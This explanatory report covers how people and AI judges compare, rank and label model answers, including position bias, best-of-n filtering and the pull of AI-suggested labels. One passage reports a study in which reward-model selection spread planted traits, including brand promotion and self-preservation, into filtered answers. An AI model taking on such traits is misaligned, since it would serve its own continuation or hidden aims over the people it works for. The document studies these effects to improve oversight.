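When a labeler picks the best of four answers, the pick shows which answer they prefer in three of the six possible pairs. Picking the worst as well adds two more pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A full ranking of K answers gives a preference for all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking ten answers gives 45.

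A rating shows whether an answer is good, which a comparison doesn't, but it can miss small differences between answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, labellers preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases. The labellers could not call a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. Without that option, people may pick a winner from two bad answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model answers in several languages, people picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they judged that both answers contained made-up information.

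### Why pairs from one ranking are not separate evidence

If a labeller overlooks a serious error in answer D and ranks D first of four, the result is three wrong preference pairs. If three different people had each compared D with one of the other answers, each would have had a chance to notice the error.

The loss is easy to calculate if the answers are equally good and people rank them at random. D is then equally likely to win none, one, two or all three of its pairs, which gives its number of wins a variance of 1.25. With three independent comparisons, the variance would be 0.75. The three pairs from one ranking are therefore worth only 1.8 independent comparisons. For a ranking of K answers, the figure is

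3(K − 1) / (K + 1)

which never reaches 3, however long the list. In a ranking of ten, each answer's nine pairs are worth about 2.5 independent comparisons, so an analyst who counts them as nine will report a margin of error only about half as wide as it should be. To avoid this, analysts can estimate the margin by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

Ranking may still be an efficient use of raters' time. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated ranking and direct pairwise comparison with 1,000 texts. Pairs taken from rankings generally recovered the true order less well than the same number of direct comparisons. But three rounds of ranking the texts in lists of ten did about as well as 24 rounds of comparing pairs (correlations with the true order of 0.93 and 0.92), with an eighth of the effort.

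That estimate treats ranking ten texts as the same amount of work as five comparisons. This is about right for the amount of reading, but too low for the number of decisions, since sorting ten items in pairs can take 22 comparisons. People may also tire or lose track, so the saving needs to be tested with real labellers.

### How reliable the formats are

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) is the best-known comparison of best-worst picks with ratings, and it predates today's language models. It used judgements of how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one task, people rated each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most and least positive. A term's best-worst score was the share of times people chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as least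 positive.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split the responses at random into halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst picks and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best-worst picks and 0.17 for ratings.

Best-worst picks needed only 30% as many responses as ratings to reach a correlation of 0.95. But each response covered four terms instead of one, so people read 20% more terms in total. The extra reading hardly matters for single words. With answers of several hundred words, reading may take up most of the labeller's time, and the saving could disappear.

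Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared pairwise comparisons with ratings using 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from pairwise comparisons (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than when they came from ratings (0.697). All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when their preferences were inferred from their ratings.

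The comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. In 108 hours, the experts could have rated every painting about 15 times, and an average of several ratings would probably be more reliable than one. Still, comparisons and ratings can be useful together. Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to rank the paintings, and the ratings on which experts agreed most closely to place that ranking on a five-point scale.

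Individual experts in this study chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. These rates are not evidence of position bias, a preference for one side of the screen, because an unbiased expert would also choose A more often if the better paintings tended to appear there. To test for position bias, researchers need to show the same pairs in both orders, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with pairs of model answers.

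High agreement in a published dataset may be a poor measure of how well people label. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the pairs where labellers still disagreed widely or had no clear preference. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The remaining labels may well be better for training, but the filtering did not make the labellers more accurate.

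### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually turn pairwise labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor i, which may be an answer or a whole language model, a quality βᵢ, and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ))

This is Luce's choice rule, described earlier, for a list of two. The natural logarithm of the odds that i wins is βᵢ − βⱼ, so gaps in quality can be added together. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y two times out of three, a gap of 0.69, and Y to Z three times out of four, a gap of 1.10. The gap between X and Z should then be 1.79, so people should prefer X to Z six times out of seven.

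If people favour whichever answer comes first, the log-odds that it wins become

β(first) − β(second) + γ

where γ is the advantage of coming first. Suppose X and Y are equally good but people choose the first answer 60% of the time. Then γ is 0.41. If X always comes first, the standard model will put X ahead by 0.41, and collecting more labels will only make the wrong result look more certain.

Putting the answers in random order stops position from favouring either model, but it makes real differences look smaller. If the true gap in quality scores is 1 and γ, the bias towards the first answer, is 0.41, the estimated gap is 0.96. If γ is 2, so that people choose the first of two equal answers 88% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.45. Analysts who recorded the order can correct this by estimating γ along with the quality scores.

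Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected programmers' choices between pairs of suggested code completions. Their code editor extension shows two completions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. The extension puts the models in random order and records which was on top. In three months, it collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

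The typical user took 7 seconds to choose, which Chi and colleagues see as a sign that people considered both completions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) treats the same kind of data more cautiously and keeps only votes for the second completion, because some users may accept the first without looking at the other. This filter works well if the users who look at both completions compare them fairly, since every vote for the second comes from one of those users. But if everyone slightly favours the first completion, the filter exaggerates differences between models. With a true gap of 1 and a γ of 0.41, the remaining votes would give a gap of 1.19.

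### Do people favour the first answer?

The few direct measurements suggest that position has little effect on people who compare two model answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair and the sides assigned at random. They found no preference for the first or second answer (p = 0.593), and with nearly 3,000 judgements they had a good chance of detecting a preference of about 3 percentage points.

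The study may understate the problem in ordinary work. Its text was blurred, and people had to move the mouse over it to read it. This let the researchers track reading, but it may also have made people read more deliberately than, for example, a programmer who can accept the first suggestion with one key.

*PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and people's verdicts stayed the same in more than 90% of these cases on average. Order therefore probably changed fewer than one verdict in ten, and some of the changes may have had other causes. Only 68% of preferences stayed the same in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where three days passed between judgements. The time between judgements and how close the answers are in quality may matter more than the order of the answers.

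Some datasets seem to show a position bias that may instead reflect differences in answer quality. Labellers in the Wang study preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have favoured the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgements about persuasion, has a similar problem, because the correct option was usually second in the cases people saw.

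Position within an answer may matter more than position on the screen. People in the de Langis study rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words) than of the one they chose (about 16). Stopping early is sensible when an answer is clearly worse. People who read less did not disagree with each other more often, but people who all miss the same error near the end will agree and still be wrong. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking labellers questions about the later part of each answer.

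Few experiments seem to vary the number of model answers people see. People are less accurate with longer face lists and larger lineups, which suggests that reviewers will also do worse with eight answers than with two, but doesn't show how much worse. The order of the answers could also have a large effect in a list of eight, even if its effect is small with two. Fingerprint examiners, for example, spent less time on prints near the end of a list of 15.

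### What an AI filter leaves for the reviewer

In best-of-n review, an AI often scores many answers and shows a person only the few that score highest. Any errors left in those answers are ones the AI didn't detect or didn't penalize heavily. If people notice the same kinds of error as the AI, they will also find these errors hard to see.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, where 50 are right, 40 have an obvious error and 10 have a subtle one. A filter passes 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with subtle errors. A reviewer accepts every right answer and catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones.

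| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 45 |
| Answers with obvious errors | 40 | 4 |
| Answers with subtle errors | 10 | 8 |
| Share of wrong answers the reviewer catches | 78% | 50% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 12% |

Filtering answers with a scorer before review improves the final result, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. A developer who tested reviewers on unfiltered answers would overestimate how well they catch errors after filtering. A scorer that checks something people can't easily see, such as whether a program passes hidden tests, should leave a larger share of errors that reviewers can spot than one that scores appearance.

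Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after a model had trained on human preferences. They did not test filtering, but choosing the highest-scoring of many answers also selects for approval, so it could have a similar effect without any further training.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that this kind of selection can also spread traits nobody asked for. They trained a language model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model.

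When the reward model chose the best of 16 answers, 60% of its choices mentioned "AI", compared with 20% of answers taken without selection. GPT-4.1, whose labels trained the reward model, chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. But its labels recorded only which answer was better, so the reward model learned to favour mentions of "AI" as well as quality.

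Training the reward model on people's labels would have had much the same result. In a survey using the same task, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not in 36.05% of the labelled pairs, while the reverse was true in 1.31%. The selection effect also appeared with traits such as promoting a brand or seeking self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked each trait to quality, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise in ordinary models. Where a link does exist, every answer on a filtered list may share the trait, leaving a reviewer who dislikes it with no alternative.

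### Order and list length also affect AI rankers

The AI that draws up a shortlist has biases, and developers should measure them separately from the biases of the people who choose from it. The results below all come from tests of AI systems and are not evidence about people.

Position bias varies widely between AIs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts. The model picked the text shown first between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run order decided the outcome for 40% of items. But 12 of the 15 models in *PerSo* chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favoured the second. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) also reports a small effect among AI judges that ranked five answers. An answer came top between 17.9% and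 22.4% of the time, depending on where it appeared, compared with 20% if position had no influence.

AI judges can also give different verdicts when shown the same answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

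Longer lists make AI rankers less accurate too. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models between 5 and 160 candidates, exactly one of which was correct. As the list grew, the models became less accurate and increasingly favoured early candidates. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt did not cause the same decline, so length alone doesn't explain it. With 160 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was about 20 percentage points more accurate when it chose from small groups before a final round, or when the researchers combined its choices from several shuffled orders.

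Shuffling the answers once would have been fair to the models that wrote them, but it would not have raised average coverage. If a right answer survives the filter 80% of the time in the first half of the prompt and 60% of the time in the second, a random order gives every right answer the same 70% chance. Running the filter in several orders and combining the results can raise coverage, because the AI may notice an answer in one order that it overlooks in another.

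Adding an option can also change how an AI compares the existing options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option. Adding a single option typically shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even though some of the added options had almost no chance of being chosen. With 255 options, the typical shift was a factor of 2.2 to 2.8.

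Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed this effect, but it then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from separate scoring. Rewriting losing answers to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of the AI judges' pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores. A developer should therefore test both formats on answers of known quality before choosing one for the filter.

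### A worked labelling design

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models, X and Y, gives better answers to 400 programming questions. The answers are long, so the developer chooses pairwise comparisons over rankings. Three people judge each pair, which gives 1,200 judgements.

1. **Assign the order.** The software puts X first in half of the judgements, chosen at random, and records the order each time. It hides the models' names.
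2. **Ask two questions.** Labellers say which answer is better and by how much, then whether each answer is good enough to use. The second question shows when a winner is merely the less bad of two failures.
3. **Add pairs with known errors.** The developer puts an error into some otherwise good answers, at the beginning in some and near the end in others. If labellers miss many more of the late errors, they are probably not reading to the end.
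4. **Repeat some pairs.** Each person judges a few pairs again several days later, in the original order. This shows how often verdicts change when the order does not.

Suppose people prefer X in 62% of the 600 judgements where it comes first and in 54% of those where it comes second. The log-odds are 0.49 and 0.16. Their average, 0.325, is the quality gap between the models. Half their difference, 0.165, is γ, the advantage of coming first. If position had no effect, people would prefer X about 58% of the time, but the developer would have reported 62% if X had always come first.

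The developer should also check how often each person picks the first answer, because γ would be near zero if half of the labellers favoured the first answer and half the second. Comparing random halves of the labels cannot replace this check. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in model answers, reports correlations of about 0.97 between halves of its human labels. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, and the study also randomised the order of the answers. But if every labeller had seen the same answer first, both halves would have contained the same bias and could have agreed just as well.

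The three judgements of each pair are not independent, because a question that is difficult for one labeller is difficult for the others. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on X's overall share would be about 2.8 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between judgements of the same pair, it is about 3.6. Using more questions with fewer labellers each would make the comparison more precise for the same number of judgements, but would show less about how much people disagree.

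If the developer then uses X for best-of-n review, the reviewers need a separate test. For a random quarter of the questions, the software can show four unfiltered programs instead of the four that the AI scored highest. The developer can run every program, including those the filter removed, on hidden tests to see which ones work. The developer can then measure how often reviewers pick a working program from each kind of list and how often they accept a faulty one, and compare these results with how often the AI's first choice works when no one reviews it.

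## Labelling with AI suggestions and measuring their pull

To save time, researchers and developers often have an AI label their data and then ask people to check the labels. The suggested labels are a shortlist, sometimes of only one item, though labellers can usually reject them and give other answers. When someone accepts a suggestion they would not have thought of, the AI may have corrected an oversight or caused an error. The finished label looks the same either way, so to measure the AI's influence, researchers must compare these labels with labels from people who did not see the suggestions.

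### An experiment with 410 labellers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that made this comparison with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. People marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it.

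One group worked without help, and three groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. The first saw a plain list below the quote, the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested themes highlighted among the answer options. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, and once with 200 quotes from discussions in Boston, which had their own set of 41 themes.

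Contrary to the researchers' prediction, suggestions did not make people faster. On the New York quotes, people averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Only the assisted groups had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the extra time. People with suggestions were more confident in their answers, but they did no better or worse on simple questions checking their understanding of the task.

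Suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested themes people also chose for the New York quotes.

| Number of people who chose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Telling people the themes came from AI made little difference, while highlighting them in advance produced the most unanimous choices. With Llama's suggestions, the majority chose 65% of the suggested themes.

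A majority vote does not cancel this influence, because all five people saw the same suggestions. Voting can even magnify the influence. Suppose each person has a 45% chance of choosing a theme alone and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. If they vote independently, the chance that at least three of the five choose it rises from 41% to 84%.

The change would also affect what a researcher concluded from the discussions. Without suggestions, the majority found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motivations. With GPT-4's plain list, they found 19, and the motivation tied for second most common.

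### Scoring a model on labels that it suggested

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct) with recall (the share of the cases needing that label that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

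Suppose a model gives a theme to 20 quotes, while people working alone give it to 10, and 8 quotes are on both lists. The model's precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.53. A second group of people then sees the model's suggestions and gives the theme to 18 quotes, 17 of which were on the model's list. The model's F1 is now 0.89, although its labels have not changed.

Schroeder and colleagues measured a rise of this kind. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York themes was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase on any theme was GPT-4's, from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education by community organisations. On one theme where GPT-4 already agreed well with unassisted people (0.81), its score did not change.

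This kind of evaluation is circular, because the model helped produce the answers it is scored against. Some of the increase may still be legitimate, since unassisted people may have overlooked themes that GPT-4 found, and the task had no verified answers to check against. But the score would also rise if people had accepted bad suggestions, so the increase is not evidence that the model is accurate.

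Taking the suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, so labellers who followed one would probably move closer to the other. It is safer to have people label the test cases without seeing any model's output, even if they use suggestions for the training data. Agreement between labellers, which researchers often treat as a sign of reliability, rises when everyone sees the same suggestions, whether or not the suggestions are right.

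### How much weight experts give an AI's estimate

Online workers doing a vague task may be unusually easy to influence. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

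When the answer is a number, the AI's influence can be expressed as a weight, w:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI say 50% and settles on 40% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model across all the images, the average weight was 0.44 on the AI and 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A simpler measure of how far each estimate moved averaged 0.51. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

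A weight of about one half is not necessarily a sign of bias. If the expert's and the AI's errors are independent and typically the same size, a plain average is the most accurate combination, and it gives the AI a weight of 0.5. If the errors are still independent but the AI's are typically half as large, the best weight for the AI is 0.8. The experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

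However, the AI's suggestions did some harm that the average doesn't show. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate falls below that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. The experts gave the AI less weight when its estimate was poor, but they did not ignore it.

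These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images twice without it. People's estimates vary from day to day, so some would have crossed the 25% line anyway. An expert whose first estimate was unusually low will tend to give a higher one the second time, and if the AI's estimate is close to the truth, this looks like a move towards the AI.

### When accepting a suggestion is right

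ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, shows how proposed labels can shape a dataset. Its creators searched the web for each category's name, then asked people which of the resulting images contained that object. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked people the same question about 10,000 of the images, using several possible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the images, people accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

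People had no reason to reject a label that was nearly right, because they did not know what the other categories were. A non-expert asked whether a photograph shows a particular terrier will probably say yes, without knowing that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. When people had to pick the main object from several labels, they accepted far fewer labels. A list of plausible alternatives is therefore better than a single suggestion if the labels are easy to confuse.

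Later projects used AI models to draw up these lists. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) first collected about 13 labels per image from a group of models, then kept only six of the models, which cut the average to 7.4 labels and still included 97.1% of the correct ones. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained labellers to go through all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with models' predictions on the screen. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, but acknowledge that the predictions may have nudged the labellers.

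The best evidence that the predictions helped comes from an earlier stage of the same project. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a second check of 2,972 difficult images on which the labellers had disagreed with ImageNet. For each image, labellers saw four answers in random order, without their sources: the original label, their team's correction, and the predictions of GPT-4o and another model. For about half the images, they adopted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or together with the team's earlier one.

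The labellers did not know which answers were the AI's, so deference to AI cannot explain those choices. Many of the team's corrections had probably been wrong, and the suggestions exposed them. But no group checked the images again without GPT-4o's answers, so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have found just by looking again. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images also rose from 34% to 55% under the revised labels, but that increase is circular in the same way as the F1 scores.

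Agreeing with an AI is an error only when the AI is wrong, so a designer has to look separately at the cases where it is right and where it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) defines under-reliance as how often people are wrong when the AI is right. It defines over-reliance as how much more often people are wrong with the AI's help than without it, in cases where the AI is wrong.

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. When it is right, its suggestions raise people's accuracy from 70% to 90%, and when it is wrong, they lower it from 50% to 35%. Under-reliance is 10% and over-reliance is 15 percentage points, yet overall accuracy rises from 66% to 79%. If people's reactions stayed the same, the suggestions would help as long as the AI was right in more than 43% of cases. The AI alone would still be slightly more accurate than the people it assists, so the designer should ask whether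 their review is worth having.

Being suspicious of the AI leads to errors too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Those with a low opinion of AI rejected more of the right figures, but they were still more accurate because they accepted fewer of the wrong ones. However, the researchers had made four of the seven scored figures wrong, which gave an advantage to people inclined to reject them.

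Which reviewer is more accurate can depend on how many of the figures are wrong. A suspicious reviewer might catch 70% of wrong figures and reject 15% of right ones, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and rejects 8%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the suspicious reviewer judges 76% of figures correctly and the trusting one 74%. If only 5% are wrong, the suspicious reviewer judges 84% correctly and the trusting one 90%.

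Preference labelling is an exception to this defence of suggestions. The label is supposed to record what the person prefers, so an AI should not show its prediction first, even if it usually predicts correctly. If it did, the developer would not know whether the person had a view of their own.

### Suggestions before or after a first judgement

As with rankings and scores, a designer can hold back suggested labels until people have made a first judgement. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, at the language-learning company Duolingo. Before any model output was considered, labellers read short sentences in 11 languages and marked what each implied about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection of cases and some of the disagreements between labeller and model, and kept the labeller's answer unless there was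 clear evidence against it.

Checking the model's output afterwards is useful because people often miss sentences that need a label. Gao and colleagues compared the company's older labels with the revised ones and found that the labels people had given were mostly right, but that for many attributes people had missed about half of the sentences that needed the label. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the model and the older labels disagreed on them, so the usual miss rate is probably lower.

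Gao and colleagues adopted this order as a precaution and did not test it against showing suggestions first. The first judgements were also not wholly independent of AI, because GPT-4o had helped draft the labellers' guidelines. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) took the opposite approach in a much smaller project. Its two labellers tried working without the model's labels, then went back to correcting visible ones for the remaining 160 texts.

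Having people answer before they see the AI's suggestions gives the designer a record of what each person thought without help, but it means they must do the whole task themselves. This may take little extra time, since suggestions saved no time in the Schroeder experiment. People may also stick to their first answer when the AI's is better. A designer could find out which order gives more accurate labels by randomly assigning labellers to one or the other and scoring both groups on cases with known answers.

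Reviewing only the disagreements can also overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a labeller and a model disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and an expert who is always right sides with the model on 80 of them. The model now matches 88% of the final labels. But if the labeller and the model were both wrong on another 50, the model's real accuracy is 83%. Nobody will find any of those 50 errors unless the expert also reviews a random sample of the cases on which the labeller and the model agreed.

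### A test for any shortlist

A designer can use four checks to measure a shortlist's influence during ordinary work. Each detects a different problem, so a shortlist that passes one may still fail another.

The first way to measure the list's pull is to withhold it in a random share of cases. Suppose people give the AI's first choice in 50% of 400 cases without the list and 62% of 3,600 cases with it. The difference is about 4.6 standard errors, too large to be chance. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) suggests a simple model in which people accept a proposed label outright some of the time and otherwise judge as usual. In this example, they would accept it outright in (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 24%, of cases.

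This check shows that the list changes people's answers, but finding out whether it improves them requires cases with known answers. The check also takes a lot of work in best-of-n review, because a reviewer without the list has to write the program. A designer could use it on only a few of those tasks, or show the list without the AI's ranking, which measures the effect of the ranking but not of the list itself.

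The second check is to shuffle the candidates and count how often people pick each position. With four options, each position should receive about 25% of the picks. Suppose the top position receives 124 of 400 picks, or 31%. If position had no effect, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.0217

The excess of 6 percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. People would produce this excess if they picked the top option automatically in 8% of cases and ignored position in the rest. If they are otherwise right 70% of the time when the answer is on the list, the automatic picks lower their accuracy to 66.4%.

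The calculation assumes that the 400 picks are independent. If 20 people made 20 picks each, a few who habitually chose the top option could produce much of the excess. Even a correlation of 0.05 between picks by the same person would reduce the excess to about 2.0 standard errors, which is weak evidence. As with pairs of answers, an even split can occur when different people have opposite habits. This check also cannot detect the influence of a persuasive explanation beside the AI's preferred option.

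The third check is to repeat some cases several days later, some with the positions swapped and others in the original order, as in the labelling design described earlier, and compare how often answers change. If 22% change when the positions are swapped and 15% change when they aren't, order probably accounts for about 7 percentage points. A person who gives the same wrong answer both times will still pass this check.

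The last check is to plant cases with known answers, some where the AI's suggestion is wrong and some where it is right, and measure how often people accept the wrong suggestions and reject the right ones. With 100 planted errors, an acceptance rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a small test can detect only serious problems.

Planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A designer who planted only typing errors would greatly overestimate how well reviewers catch errors. Designers also can't plant kinds of error they don't know about.

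Planting many errors can also make people more alert than usual. If an AI is normally wrong 2% of the time and the designer plants errors in 10% of cases, wrong suggestions become about six times as common. Beck and colleagues found that starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones did not noticeably change how people judged the next seven. This is mildly reassuring, but labellers who work on the same task for weeks have much longer to notice how often the AI is wrong, so it is best to keep planted errors rare and spread them over a longer period.
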